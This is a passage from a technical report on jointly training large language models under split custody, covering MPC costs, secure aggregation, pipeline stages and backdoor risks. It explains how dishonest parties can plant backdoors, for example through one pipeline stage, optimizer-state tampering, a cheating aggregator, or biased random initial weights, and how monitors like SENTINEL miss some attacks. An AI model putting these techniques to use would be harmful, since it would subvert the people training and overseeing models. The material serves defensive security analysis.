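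Scaling the traffic by the number of tokens, layers and width is therefore better. Without the optimizer, VeilTune's traffic on SST-2 is 41.5 megabytes per token for eight blocks, or 5.2 megabytes per token per block. The other three tasks use between 38 and 51 megabytes per token.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is convenient for comparison because Meta published its design. It has 405 billion weights in 126 blocks and a width of 16,384, which is 16 times that of RoBERTa-large. Multiplying 5.2 megabytes per token per block by 126 blocks, and by 16 for the greater width, gives about 10 gigabytes per token. Scaling by the amount of arithmetic alone would give about 140 gigabytes.

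Meta trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so each party would exchange about 1.6 × 10²³ bytes. If half of this goes in each direction, a connection of one terabit per second would take about 21,000 years to carry it. To finish in one year, the parties would need about 21,000 such connections. Large undersea cables carry a few hundred terabits per second.

The parties could put their machines in neighboring buildings and connect them with many cables. Meta used about 16,000 processors for around 80 days. If each party had that many, and each pair of corresponding processors had a 3-gigabit connection like VeilTune's, the transfer would take about 430 years. Transfer alone would make training take about 2,000 times as long, which is close to the estimate from arithmetic. The 21,000-year figure is for all of these processors sharing a single terabit link.

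### Costs that the 10 gigabytes leave out

The largest omission is the length of the texts. In attention, which lets each token draw on other tokens, a model computes a score for every pair of tokens and passes the scores through softmax, so the number of scores grows with the square of the length. VeilTune's inputs had at most 128 tokens, and its figures imply at least 500 bytes of traffic per score. Llama's standard training texts had 8,192 tokens. If each was one continuous text, the model would score each token against about 4,100 earlier ones on average, in each of 128 parallel attention computations in each of 126 blocks. These 66 million scores would add more than 30 gigabytes of traffic per token and roughly quadruple the total.

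The parties could use a form of attention that requires less communication. *SecP-Tuning* replaces softmax with an approximation based on random cosines, which lets the model summarize the other tokens once instead of comparing every pair. This cut the data exchanged in a forward pass by almost three quarters. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points on SST-2, but it fell from 91.5 to 85.2 percent on Yelp.

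Keeping the base weights secret would also raise the figure, because the parties would have to exchange masked copies of every layer's inputs and gradients. For Llama, these copies come to about half a gigabyte per token. The parties would also have to mask the weights again after every update, but one masked copy serves all the tokens in a batch.

The optimizer would then have to update every weight instead of a small adapter. VeilTune exchanges about 25 kilobytes for each weight that Adam updates, mainly because the inverse square root requires many comparisons. For 405 billion weights, that is about 10 petabytes per update, or about 0.6 gigabytes per token in Llama's largest batches, of 16 million tokens. With small batches, the optimizer's traffic would far exceed that of the rest of the step. Updating all of RoBERTa-large this way would add about 9 terabytes to each SST-2 step, which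 now exchanges 26 gigabytes.

Even with unlimited bandwidth, network latency would make training slow. VeilTune needs about 150 rounds of messages per block, so a step with 126 blocks would need about 19,000. Llama's training schedule had 1.2 million steps, which would bring the total to 23 billion rounds. The parties would spend seven months waiting for messages if each round took 0.8 milliseconds, and 29 years if each took 40 milliseconds. They could use larger batches to reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain batch size this stops helping.

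### Protecting only the last stage

The parties could train most of the model in the ordinary way and use MPC only where they most need it. The obvious candidate is a final adapter, which has few weights and needs few examples. Two companies or governments could afford to train one with MPC. Suppose two parties start from a public model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and train an adapter in its last eight blocks on 100 million tokens of short texts. By the same scaling, they would exchange about 0.66 gigabytes per token. The transfer would take about three days at one terabit per second in each direction. If they divided the work into 1,000 steps over a long-distance connection, waiting for messages to arrive would add about 13 hours.

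An adapter trained on fixed examples can set a model's tone, teach it a specialized task or adjust when it refuses a request. But much of what developers now do after pretraining is reinforcement learning, which Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes as the stage in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. This stage seems the most important to protect, but it requires the model to write its own answers, one token at a time. If half of VeilTune's rounds belong to the forward pass, a 126-block model running entirely on shares would take about 8 seconds per token on a local network, and 21 hours for an answer of 10,000 tokens. The parties could generate many answers at once, but each would still take as long. They could shorten the wait by running the lower blocks in the clear if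 those blocks are public and whoever runs them is allowed to see the answers.

If MPC protects only the adapter, both parties still have the base model, and either can copy it and fine-tune it again without the other. They jointly control only what the adapter adds. If the adapter contains the safeguards, a party can remove them by running the base model without it. Whoever trained the base model could also have planted a backdoor in it, which the secure stage would leave in place.

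The parties also have to be careful about what passes from the protected part of the computation to the unprotected part. Xie and colleagues tested this on three earlier methods that hide the adapter but show the data owner some intermediate results. In one method, the data owner sees the output of the adapted blocks, and could use it from a single batch of 32 film reviews to build a copy that gave the same answer as the real adapter on 99.2 percent of test reviews. A model that the data owner trained alone on its own 32 examples already agreed 90.6 percent of the time, so the leak added only 8.6 percentage points. The leak mattered much more on RTE, a harder task, where the copy agreed 93 percent of the time and the data owner's own model only 72 percent.

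*Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) limits MPC to part of the model. Each data owner runs a lower section on its own machines, and three servers run the shared upper section under MPC. The servers add random noise to limit what the results reveal about any one record. Splitting the model makes it possible to train more complex models than with end-to-end MPC, but the parties must trust each owner to run its lower section correctly.

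If the parties never open the adapter, they also have to run MPC every time they use it. VeilTune's forward pass on SST-2 takes about 1.4 seconds and 0.6 gigabytes per review, even when the parties process 32 reviews together. That includes computing some derivatives that only training needs, so using the trained model would take somewhat less.

Splitting the model into pipeline stages, so that each participant holds a few layers in readable form, avoids nearly all of this overhead. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, using individually owned processors connected only by the internet. Training a model of that size with 32 blocks and a width of 4,096 on secret shares would take about 42 years for the same number of tokens, even over a connection of one terabit per second.

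## What splitting the weights and optimizer state protects

Secret shares and pipeline stages both count as split custody, because no single party holds all the weights and optimizer state in readable form. Secure aggregation does not split custody, because every party sees the model. Each party calculates a gradient from its own data, and the parties add up their gradients under masks so that nobody sees anyone else's.

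The table compares the arrangements. It leaves out bad training data, which any party that contributes data can supply in all of them.

| Arrangement | Who can read the model | What one party can change alone | What the others notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret shares, honest-but-curious protocol | Only a group that meets the threshold | Any shared value, without seeing it | Nothing, unless accuracy drops |
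| Secret shares, malicious-secure protocol | Only a group that meets the threshold | Nothing, though it can stop the run | A failed check |
| Pipeline stages | Each party reads its own stage, and all the holders together can read the whole | Its own stage, in any way | Disrupted training, but probably not a careful change |
| Secure aggregation | Everyone | A contributor can submit any gradient, and the server can send out a different model | Only the effect on the sum or on the model |

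### Adding up gradients under masks

Secure aggregation comes from federated learning, in which many participants train copies of one model on their own data. They send their gradients or updated copies to a server, which averages them and sends back the average. The participants never send their data, but their gradients can reveal it. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, reconstructed training images pixel by pixel and training texts token by token. The participants therefore need to hide their individual gradients from the server.

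Suppose three contributors want to add 7, 12 and 5 modulo 100. Each pair agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its number and the other subtracts from its own. Contributors 1 and 2 agree on 40, 1 and 3 on 85, and 2 and 3 on 31.

- Contributor 1 sends 7 + 40 + 85 = 132, or 32.
- Contributor 2 sends 12 − 40 + 31 = 3.
- Contributor 3 sends 5 − 85 − 31 = −111, or 89.

The server adds 32, 3 and 89 and gets 124, which is 24 modulo 100, the correct total. The masks cancel because each one is added once and subtracted once.

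If contributor 3 loses its connection before sending anything, its masks do not cancel, and the server gets 35 instead of 7 + 12 = 19. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) describes the usual remedy. The contributors have already given each other shares of the keys that generate their masks. The remaining contributors send the server their shares of contributor 3's key, and the server reconstructs the leftover masks and removes them.

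With this remedy, if contributor 3 were only slow and its 89 arrived after the server had reconstructed its masks, the server could work out the 5. *SAFELearning* (2021) explains that each contributor therefore adds a second, private mask. The others help the server remove either a contributor's private mask or its pairwise masks, but never both. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), the original 2017 protocol tolerates T colluding contributors and D dropouts among N contributors as long as N − D is greater than T. With five contributors, two could drop out and two could collude.

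Masking takes little computation because it needs only addition. But it can't hide two contributors' gradients from each other, since either one can subtract its own gradient from the total to get the other's. Two rivals would need at least one more contributor that does not collude with either of them.

### Tampering with the sum or the model

Masks also hide what dishonest contributors send. A contributor can submit any numbers, and *SAFELearning* points out that the server may have no test data that would reveal the damage.

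*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how far one bad contribution can spread. Sixteen participants fine-tuned adapters for a language model and exchanged them with their neighbors, without masks or a server. One participant shared an adapter that made the model refuse any request containing a trigger word. The honest participants never trained on such examples, but they averaged their neighbors' adapters into their own and passed the backdoor on. By the last round, the worst-affected honest participant's model refused up to 78 percent of triggered requests, compared with 5 percent without an attacker.

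In the proposed defense, each participant tests the adapters it receives by prompting them, using its own adapter as a reference. Masking the adapters would keep them private but make this test impossible, because participants have to see an adapter to judge how it behaves.

*Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* offers a compromise that uses two servers. Each contributor splits its gradient into two secret shares, one for each server. The servers use Beaver triples to calculate the distance between each pair of gradients, and one of them sees these distances and drops the outliers. Neither server sees a gradient. The overhead is less than a factor of two, but distance is a crude test because two gradients equally far from an honest one could do very different damage. If one differs from it by 1 in each of a million entries and the other by 1,000 in a single entry, both are at a distance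 of 1,000.

The server is a separate risk because it distributes the model. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies a server that uses a backdoor to plant advertisements in models for medical, legal and mental health questions. For example, a model might recommend a particular clinic when a user asks for one. The backdoor worked nearly every time in most of the experiments and hardly affected other answers. The server relied on information leaked from individual gradients to keep those other answers good.

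Masks would hide that information, but the server could still tamper with the model. When the server used synthetic text instead, the backdoor worked 93 percent of the time, but the average score for ordinary answers fell from 7.7 to 4.7 out of 10. The contributors would probably notice that drop. They could also catch the server directly by publishing their masked gradients, so that everyone could repeat the addition and check the result.

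### Pipeline stages that do not fit together

In pipeline training, each participant runs a few consecutive layers. It receives activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next) from the participant before it and sends its own to the participant after it. Gradients travel in the opposite direction. No participant needs the whole model, but one that collected every stage would have a complete copy.

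Pluralis Research, a company that develops such training, wants to prevent this for commercial reasons. *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* (Long, 2024) proposes that people who contribute processors should own part of the model and earn money when others use it. They could not charge for access if someone had a free copy. A participant with only a few machines could leave and rejoin an open network under new names until it had held every stage.

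*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) prevents this by making stages copied at different times incompatible. Suppose stage 1 multiplies its input by 6 and stage 2 multiplies the result by 10, so the whole model multiplies by 60. The two holders pick a random number, say 2. The first multiplies its weight by 2 and the second divides its weight by 2, which gives 12 and 5. Later they pick 5, and the weights become 60 and 1. The model still multiplies by 60 after each change. But a thief who copied stage 1 after the first change and stage 2 after the second would have a model that multiplies by 12 × 1 = 12.

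Real stages pass long lists of numbers to each other, so the holders use a random invertible matrix T instead of a single number. If the first stage ends with weight matrix V and the next begins with weight matrix U, they replace V with VT and U with T⁻¹U. The product VTT⁻¹U is still VU. A thief who copied the two stages at different times would need the product of all the random matrices applied between those times to make the copies work together. In the one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, this product is a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix.

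The holders delete each matrix T after using it. But a thief that holds stage 1 during one change and stage 2 during the next knows the only matrix it needs, so new participants have to wait for two changes before they receive a stage. Long and colleagues mostly use random rotations, because repeated stretching and shrinking would build up rounding errors.

In a network with eight stages and ten copies of each, an attacker with one in a thousand of the machines would almost certainly have held every stage at least once after 1,000 rounds of leaving and rejoining. By Long and colleagues' formula, the chance that it had held a compatible set would be less than one in a billion.

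Changing the matrices every 100 steps added 1.6 percent to the training time in experiments with GPT-2, an older language model, and the final loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss from ordinary training at all three model sizes. Long and colleagues simulated the computer network on a single machine, so delays in a real one could differ.

A thief could also try to repair mismatched stages by training them further. Long and colleagues tested this on the Llama model with mismatches between all its layers. Before the further training, the model predicted text about as badly as an untrained one. Bringing it to a reasonable level took at least 60 percent of the tokens needed to reach that level from scratch.

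Splitting the weights and optimizer state protects against copying by small participants in a large network. A company or government that could afford a joint frontier run might still find a 40 percent discount attractive. The test broke the model at every layer. If two parties instead held half of the layers each, either party's half would be intact, and it might need much less training to replace the rest.

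Long and colleagues also warn that if nobody can assemble the weights, nobody can inspect them for safety or disable them. They suggest that a diverse group of participants monitor the model's behavior instead.

### A backdoor planted from one stage

The transforms do not restrict what a holder does to its own stage. In his 2024 essay, Long argues that an open training setup matters more than access to the weights for interpreting a model's behavior, because an open setup prevents the "poisoned model risk." But public code and data do not show whether every holder is running that code.

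Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, showed that one dishonest holder can plant a backdoor in a model. They fine-tuned a one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 on conversations about finance, and divided it into four stages of four layers each. The attacker held only the second stage, where it could read neither the prompts nor the answers. The fine-tuned model responded safely to 80 percent of harmful requests, but to only 6 percent when they included a trigger word.

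After the finished model was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, the backdoor still worked in about 60 percent of cases. The loss on held-out finance conversations was almost the same as in honest training, so partners who monitored it would have had no warning.

The experiment covers one small model and one fine-tuning dataset. The attacker also had to know the original model and which layers it held, but partners in a joint project would normally know both. Two rivals who divided a model evenly would each hold twice the attacker's share of the layers. The one with the first half could also read the incoming text, and the other could read the output.

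A readable stage of the model is more useful to an attacker than a secret share. The attacker in Jagielski and colleagues' work had to choose its errors blindly, while the one in Ersoy and colleagues' work could read and edit a quarter of a working language model.

### Monitoring the traffic between stages

The partners could check what each holder sends. *SENTINEL* (Mohaghegh Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) puts a trusted verifier between every two stages and has several workers run copies of each stage. The verifier keeps a running average of the activations and gradients that pass through it. It compares each new message with that average on four measures, using thresholds based on how much honest workers vary. A worker is removed after exceeding a threshold five times, although 100 consecutive clean steps cancel one violation. An extreme deviation leads to an immediate ban.

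The table shows some results from the main experiments, which used a language model with 0.6 billion weights, 16 stages and eight workers per stage, two of them malicious. The F1 score combines the share of banned workers that were malicious with the share of malicious workers that the verifiers caught. Without any attack, the final loss was 3.82.

| Attack | F1 score | Final loss with verifiers | Final loss without verifiers |
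|---|---|---|---|
| Sending zeros as activations | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Sending activations from 100 steps earlier | 94.1% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Adding noise to activations | 88.0% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Reversing the sign of 10% of gradient entries | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

The paper reports F1 scores consistently above 90 percent in its introduction, but above 85 percent in its conclusion. The score was below both figures, at 80 percent, when malicious workers used a mixture of attacks on a model with about 4 billion weights. The verifiers also never detected some kinds of gradient tampering, including the last one in the table.

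Mohaghegh Dolatabadi and colleagues compared more than 75 attack setups and concluded that the verifiers catch the most harmful attacks, although weak ones may slip through. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that small undetected changes can move the training result only a limited distance from a result honest training could produce. This is reassuring if the attacker wants to ruin the model. It is less reassuring against someone planting a backdoor, who wants the loss to stay low, because a small change in the weights can have a large effect on triggered inputs. The researchers list backdoors among the threats that remain.

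SENTINEL's assumptions are also a poor fit for two rivals. It requires trusted verifiers, honest holders for the first and last stages, an honest majority among the workers at every other stage, and an initial period with only honest workers. If each rival is the only holder of its half, the verifier has no other copy to compare it with.

A more direct check is to repeat the holder's calculations. An earlier method by Lu and colleagues assigns two workers to every calculation. It caught every attack in the SENTINEL comparison but halved the training speed. Repeating a random sample takes less computation. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) consider an owner who hands training steps to outside companies and recalculates some of them at random. Honest updates gradually weaken any backdoor a dishonest company plants. Checking only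 10 percent of the steps suppressed backdoors significantly without making the model worse.

However, whoever repeats a stage's calculation must be able to read that stage. In Seddik and colleagues' setup, the owner is entitled to see the whole model. But rivals who split a model to keep it from each other would have to show each other their stages or trust an outsider with both.

### What the optimizer state reveals

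Adam's two running averages reveal both the gradients and the changes to the weights, so parties that keep their weights in secret shares lose some of that protection if they leave the optimizer state readable to avoid most of Adam's traffic.

Adam's first average follows the rule m ← 0.9m + 0.1g, so anyone who reads m before and after a step can solve for the gradient g. If m rises from 0.20 to 0.23, the gradient was (0.23 − 0.9 × 0.20)/0.1 = 0.5. The second average, v, gives the gradient's square in the same way. A reader could then try to reconstruct training examples from the gradient, as Zhu, Liu and Han did. Reading m only once reveals less because m blends the gradients of many steps, with the last ten making up about 65 percent of the total. Large batches also make it harder to recover individual examples.

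The optimizer state can reveal the weights too, because Adam calculates each change to a weight from the running averages m and v and public constants. If the starting weights are public, as they are when the parties fine-tune an open model, someone who reads m and v at every step can add the changes to the starting weights and obtain the final weights without seeing any shares. If the starting weights are secret, that person still learns how each weight has changed. This is why VeilTune never opens either average.

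The optimizer state also complicates Long and colleagues' transforms. When the holders rotate the weights, they can rotate m (the running average of gradients) to match, but not v (the running average of their squares). For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same squares, (1, 1). Rotating the gradients by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0), whose squares are (0, 2) and (2, 0), so the holders can't calculate the rotated squares from the original squares alone. Long and colleagues avoided this problem by training with Muon, an optimizer that keeps a running average of gradients but not of their squares.

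### How a brief change leaves a lasting mark

A party that can alter the optimizer state can change the weights indirectly. Suppose it adds 0.01 to m for one weight just before an update, when the step size η is 0.0001 and √v stays at 0.01. The weight moves an extra 0.0001 in that step, 0.00009 in the next, and 10 percent less in each step after that. After 50 steps, only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, of the added 0.01 is left in m, but the extra moves add up to about 0.001, ten times the first one. The weight keeps this change unless later gradients reverse it.

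Later training may not remove a backdoor, because ordinary examples do not contain its trigger and their gradients may do little to weaken it. Seddik and colleagues found that honest updates do gradually remove backdoors, but their defense also uses rechecking, and Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor survived further training in most cases.

A change to v lasts much longer. About 37 percent of it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) remains after 1,000 steps. By increasing v, a cheater could hold a weight almost still, as a truncation failure can. Setting v to zero would make the weight's updates much larger. If the gradient has been constant at g for a long time, m/√v is about 1. After the reset, the next step makes v equal to 0.001g², so m/√v jumps to about 32.

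VeilTune limits this ratio to between −4 and 4. Xie and colleagues added the limit to contain numerical errors, and it does not affect honest training, where the ratio never exceeds about 3.2. It would also block the jump to 32, but a cheater could still make smaller changes over many steps.

Occasional inspections are a weak defense against tampering, because m looks almost normal again 50 steps after someone alters it. In a malicious-secure protocol, the authentication tags expose any change to m or v. Under secure aggregation, every contributor can see the summed gradient, so if the optimizer runs on that sum, each contributor can run it too and compare results. In pipeline training, each holder normally keeps the optimizer state for its own stage, so the others have nothing to compare it with.

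### Copying a model from intermediate values

Even if the weights and optimizer state stay split into shares, the parties can leak the model by revealing other values that depend on it. Xie and colleagues found that the data owner could copy the adapter from a single batch of the adapted blocks' outputs (hidden representations), with 99.2 percent agreement on film reviews.

Some protocols reveal only the model's final scores for each possible answer, but this gives limited protection. The table shows how often the data owner's copy of the adapter agreed with the real one when the data owner saw the scores from one training step of PrivTuner, a protocol based on homomorphic encryption. In the more aggressive attack, the data owner also got more scores by adding 512 public sentences to its batch, which the protocol allows.

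| Source of the copy | Film reviews (SST-2) | Logical inference (RTE) |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner's own examples, without the protocol | 90.6% | 72.4% |
| Scores on the training batch | 93.2% | 66.7% |
| Scores on the training batch and 512 public sentences | 97.8% | 87.8% |

Opening values less often would not help much either, because observing 100 steps instead of one raised the agreement by at most 2.5 percentage points. These results are consistent with the protocols' security proofs, which allow the parties to open these values.

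Pipeline training reveals hidden representations at every boundary. If party A runs the first half of a model and party B runs the second, B receives A's activations for every example. B knows both the input and the output of A's half for the examples it supplied, so it could train a copy to produce the same outputs. Xie and colleagues' adapter was small, whereas half of a large model has billions of weights, so B would need far more examples, but a long training run could supply them. Long and colleagues' transforms would not prevent this, because B must use the activations to run its own half.

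## Backdoors planted through randomness or the agreed program

The argument that a maliciously secure protocol keeps anyone from planting a backdoor depends on five premises:

1. The computation is correct. Every operation gives the result that the agreed program calls for.
2. The random coins are fair. Training needs random numbers for the initial weights and the order of the examples, among other things, and no party can steer them.
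3. The program is benign. Nobody has designed a trap into it.
4. The inputs are benign. Nobody has contributed poisoned examples.
5. Corruption stays below the threshold.

If all five conditions hold, the model comes from a clean program, clean data and chance, and any bad behavior is accidental. Malicious security ensures correct computation while the number of corrupted parties is below the threshold, but it doesn't prevent data poisoning. The parties can easily take fair coins and a benign program for granted, because they can read the program and random numbers look harmless.

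### What makes a backdoor undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for certain simple networks, a party who controls only the randomness used in training can plant a backdoor that no feasible test will find. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a service that tells them which small details to change, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

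In their definition, an honest training algorithm produces a classifier h that answers 1 or −1. A dishonest one produces a classifier h̃ together with a secret key. Whoever has the key can take any input x and compute a nearby input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T,

|Pr[T(h) = 1] − Pr[T(h̃) = 1]|

is negligible. The difference would be 1 for a test that always tells the two classifiers apart and 0 for one that only guesses. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size n, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such fraction.

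An undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably reduce accuracy, because measuring accuracy is itself an efficient test. In the black-box version of the definition, one of the two main versions, the test can only run the classifier on inputs and check the outputs. In the white-box version, the test can also use every weight.

### The signature backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues show that any classifier can be given a backdoor that black-box tests cannot detect. They start with a simple checksum. The attacker divides the entries of the input into n groups and chooses a secret bit for each group, which sets whether its number of non-negative entries must be odd or even. A small circuit added to the network checks each group and overrides the classifier if they all pass. With 20 groups, about one ordinary input in a million passes, but the attacker can make any input pass by changing the sign of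 at most one entry in each group.

Anyone who reads this circuit can also use the backdoor. The full construction therefore replaces the checksum with a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The circuit treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and it takes over the network's output only if the signature is valid. Since the network contains only the public key, even someone who has all the weights and has seen many triggered inputs cannot make a new one. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

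Further training may not remove the circuit. It stays inactive on every input that others can produce, so its weights typically get no gradient. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to protect a whole network from further training. The protected network contains three copies of the original and outputs their majority answer. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, which can't change the majority, so every gradient is zero and gradient descent changes nothing.

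A white-box inspection could find the signature circuit. The 2022 paper shows that the signature check can fit into a network of only four layers, which might help it blend in, but the paper does not prove that an inspector would miss it. In a joint project, no party could plant such a circuit by choosing random coins. It would have to be in the agreed architecture or the initial weights. If the parties kept the model in shares, they would have to run any inspection under MPC.

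### The random-features backdoor

The white-box construction needs no extra circuit. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a two-layer network. Each unit of the first layer has weights g drawn from a normal distribution and a random number b, and computes the feature cos(2π(g·x + b)) from the input x. The last layer learns a weight for each feature, and the classifier outputs the sign of the weighted sum.

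The attacker chooses a secret key k and draws each g so that g·k is very close to a half-integer, such as −0.5 or 1.5. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. The table shows two features for k = (1, 2) and x = (0.2, 0.1), with b set to 0.

| | g = (0.3, 0.6) | g = (−0.7, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| g·k | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| g·x | 0.12 | −0.13 |
| Feature at x | 0.73 | 0.68 |
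| g·(x + k) | 1.62 | −0.63 |
| Feature at x + k | −0.73 | −0.68 |

Whatever weights training gives these features, their total at x + k is the negative of their total at x, so the answer flips.

With only two dimensions, an inspector could plot the lists g as points and see parallel stripes. With hundreds of dimensions, the stripes show up only along the direction of k, and the points look normally distributed along the others. Telling these points from honest random ones is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors. It is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids (lattices), and encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem being hard. The key can also be sparse, so that it might change only 100 numbers in an input of 10,000.

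The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. It can publish those numbers afterward, because no efficient test can distinguish them from fair ones. A proof that the computation was correct would not reveal the tampering. Malicious security therefore does not prevent this attack if the agreed program lets one party supply the initial weights.

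Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. The attacker draws the weights with slightly more variance along a secret sparse direction. Detecting the extra variance is as hard as sparse principal component analysis, a statistical problem. That problem is hard if, as conjectured, no efficient algorithm can find a planted clique, which is a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

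### How far the coin attack reaches

Both white-box constructions are for networks with a single hidden layer whose random initial weights stay fixed during training. Training a language model changes nearly all the weights many times, and the 2022 paper leaves open whether a backdoor in the initial weights could survive such training.

The random-features backdoor may also give its owner little advantage over outsiders. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, credit two other researchers with noticing that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network even better than inputs made with the key.

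Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the backdoor with only two ordinary Python libraries for numerical work, as described in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. They ran standard statistical tests on the weights and behavior of clean and backdoored models and found no difference. They did not try to reproduce the argument from lattice problems. Passing statistical tests is much weaker evidence that a backdoor is undetectable than surviving the best known attacks on lattices.

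Bogdanov and colleagues extend the coin attack to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix A that compresses the input into fewer numbers. The attacker picks a random list z of 1s and −1s, then draws each row of A so that its product with z is almost zero. A(x + z) is then nearly the same as Ax, so the later layers receive almost the same numbers for the inputs x and x + z. An attacker might use this to get a forbidden image past a filter by making the network treat it like a permitted one. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody without z can efficiently find two different inputs that the network treats anywhere near as similarly.

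This backdoor is harder to detect than the earlier ones. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, even a test with unlimited computing power has an advantage of only about √(m/n), or 1 percent if the layer compresses a million numbers into 100. In one experiment, with 100 numbers compressed into 20, the planted z gave an Az of length 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms without the key reached a length of 0.09. At such extreme settings the guarantee against unlimited computing power no longer holds, although Bogdanov and colleagues think detection would still be infeasible in practice.

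The demonstration on clothing pictures compressed 784 numbers into 256, for which √(m/n) is 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little there. The theorem also requires whole-number inputs and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences very much. Language models do not normally have a frozen random first layer, and none of these results shows that biased coins could plant a secret loyalty in one. But generating fair coins takes little work compared with the rest of a joint training run, so the parties have little reason to risk using biased ones.

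### Tossing the coins together

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to protect a client who outsources training from backdoors planted through randomness. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, can generate them jointly. Two rivals need joint generation, because neither would accept random numbers from the other.

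Under MPC, the parties can generate a random number that none of them sees. Each party picks its own share at random, and the sum of the shares is random as long as at least one party picked honestly. But a network has billions of initial weights, and turning shares of uniformly random numbers into shares of normally distributed ones takes further computation. The parties could instead agree on a short public number, called a seed, and each use the same standard generator to expand it into the random numbers they need. The initial weights would then be public, but the parties could still keep the weights in shares from the first update on.

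The parties each need to commit to a number, as they do when checking authentication tags, before they announce the numbers and add them up. Otherwise, whoever announced last could choose the total. Suppose A and B want a seed from 0 to 99, and A has picked 37 and B has picked 85.

1. Each party attaches a long random string to its number and sends the other a cryptographic fingerprint of the two together.
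2. Once both fingerprints have arrived, the parties reveal their numbers and strings, and each checks that the other's match the fingerprint.
3. They add the numbers. The total is 122, so the seed is 22.

The random strings keep the parties from learning each other's numbers early. Without them, B could compute the fingerprints of all 100 possible numbers and see which one matched A's. If either party picks its number at random, every seed is equally likely, whatever the other party does. With more parties, it is enough for one of them to be honest.

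### Quitting after seeing the result

Suppose B reveals its 85 first. A now knows the seed will be 22, but B does not. If A dislikes 22, it can refuse to reveal its own number, blame a broken connection and ask to start over. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) calls this hitting the reset button.

If the parties toss a single coin and A wants heads, one chance to start over raises A's probability of getting heads from 1/2 to 3/4, and three chances raise it to 15/16. If B instead finishes alone after A quits, A still gets heads three quarters of the time.

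More elaborate protocols can reduce this bias but not eliminate it. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that in any two-party protocol with r rounds, one party has an efficient strategy that biases the coin by on the order of 1/r. *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping* (2021) notes that a later protocol by Moran, Naor and Segev matches this limit. A simpler approach is to toss many coins in a row and take the majority, but its bias shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√r. With 101 tosses, for example, changing one can alter the result only if the other 100 are evenly split, which happens about 8 percent of the time.

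Cleve's limit also applies to larger groups without an honest majority, according to *Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping via Augmented Weak Martingales* (2021). *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (Cohen, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard way to avoid the problem when there is an honest majority. The parties first compute only shares of the result, and a dishonest minority holds too few shares to reconstruct it. A cheater who quits at this stage has learned nothing, and once the shares are distributed, the majority can reconstruct the result without the cheater.

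Two parties could also agree never to start over. *An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol* (2021) notes that protocols that stop when someone quits can have negligible bias, however many parties are corrupt. A could still quit whenever the coin came up tails, but it would get no model half of the time.

Quitting and starting over gives a party little help in planting a backdoor. If fair coins produce some outcome with probability p, a party that can start over k times gets that outcome with probability at most (k + 1)p. The random-features backdoor needs every list of weights to line up with the key. In Collins and colleagues' experiments, a fair random list comes within a distance t of a half-integer with probability of about 2t. With t = 0.05, that is one in ten, so fair coins would produce 1,000 suitable lists for a key chosen in advance with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which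 is too small for any realistic number of restarts to make the backdoor likely.

Generating the random numbers from a short seed gives similar protection. The random-features attack requires the attacker to choose those numbers individually. Even a party that chose the seed by itself could not expect to find one that a sound cryptographic generator would expand into 1,000 suitable lists.

Restarts are more useful for selecting a trait that turns up often by chance. Suppose one training run in ten produced a model that leaned slightly toward A on some question. With nine restarts, A could get such a model about 65 percent of the time, but it would have to know what kind of model each seed produces. At the start of a large run, A could find out only by training a model for each seed, which it could not do properly without B's data. If A could see the finished model before B did, it could judge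 the model directly, but every restart would require both parties to repeat the entire run.

### Randomness from outside

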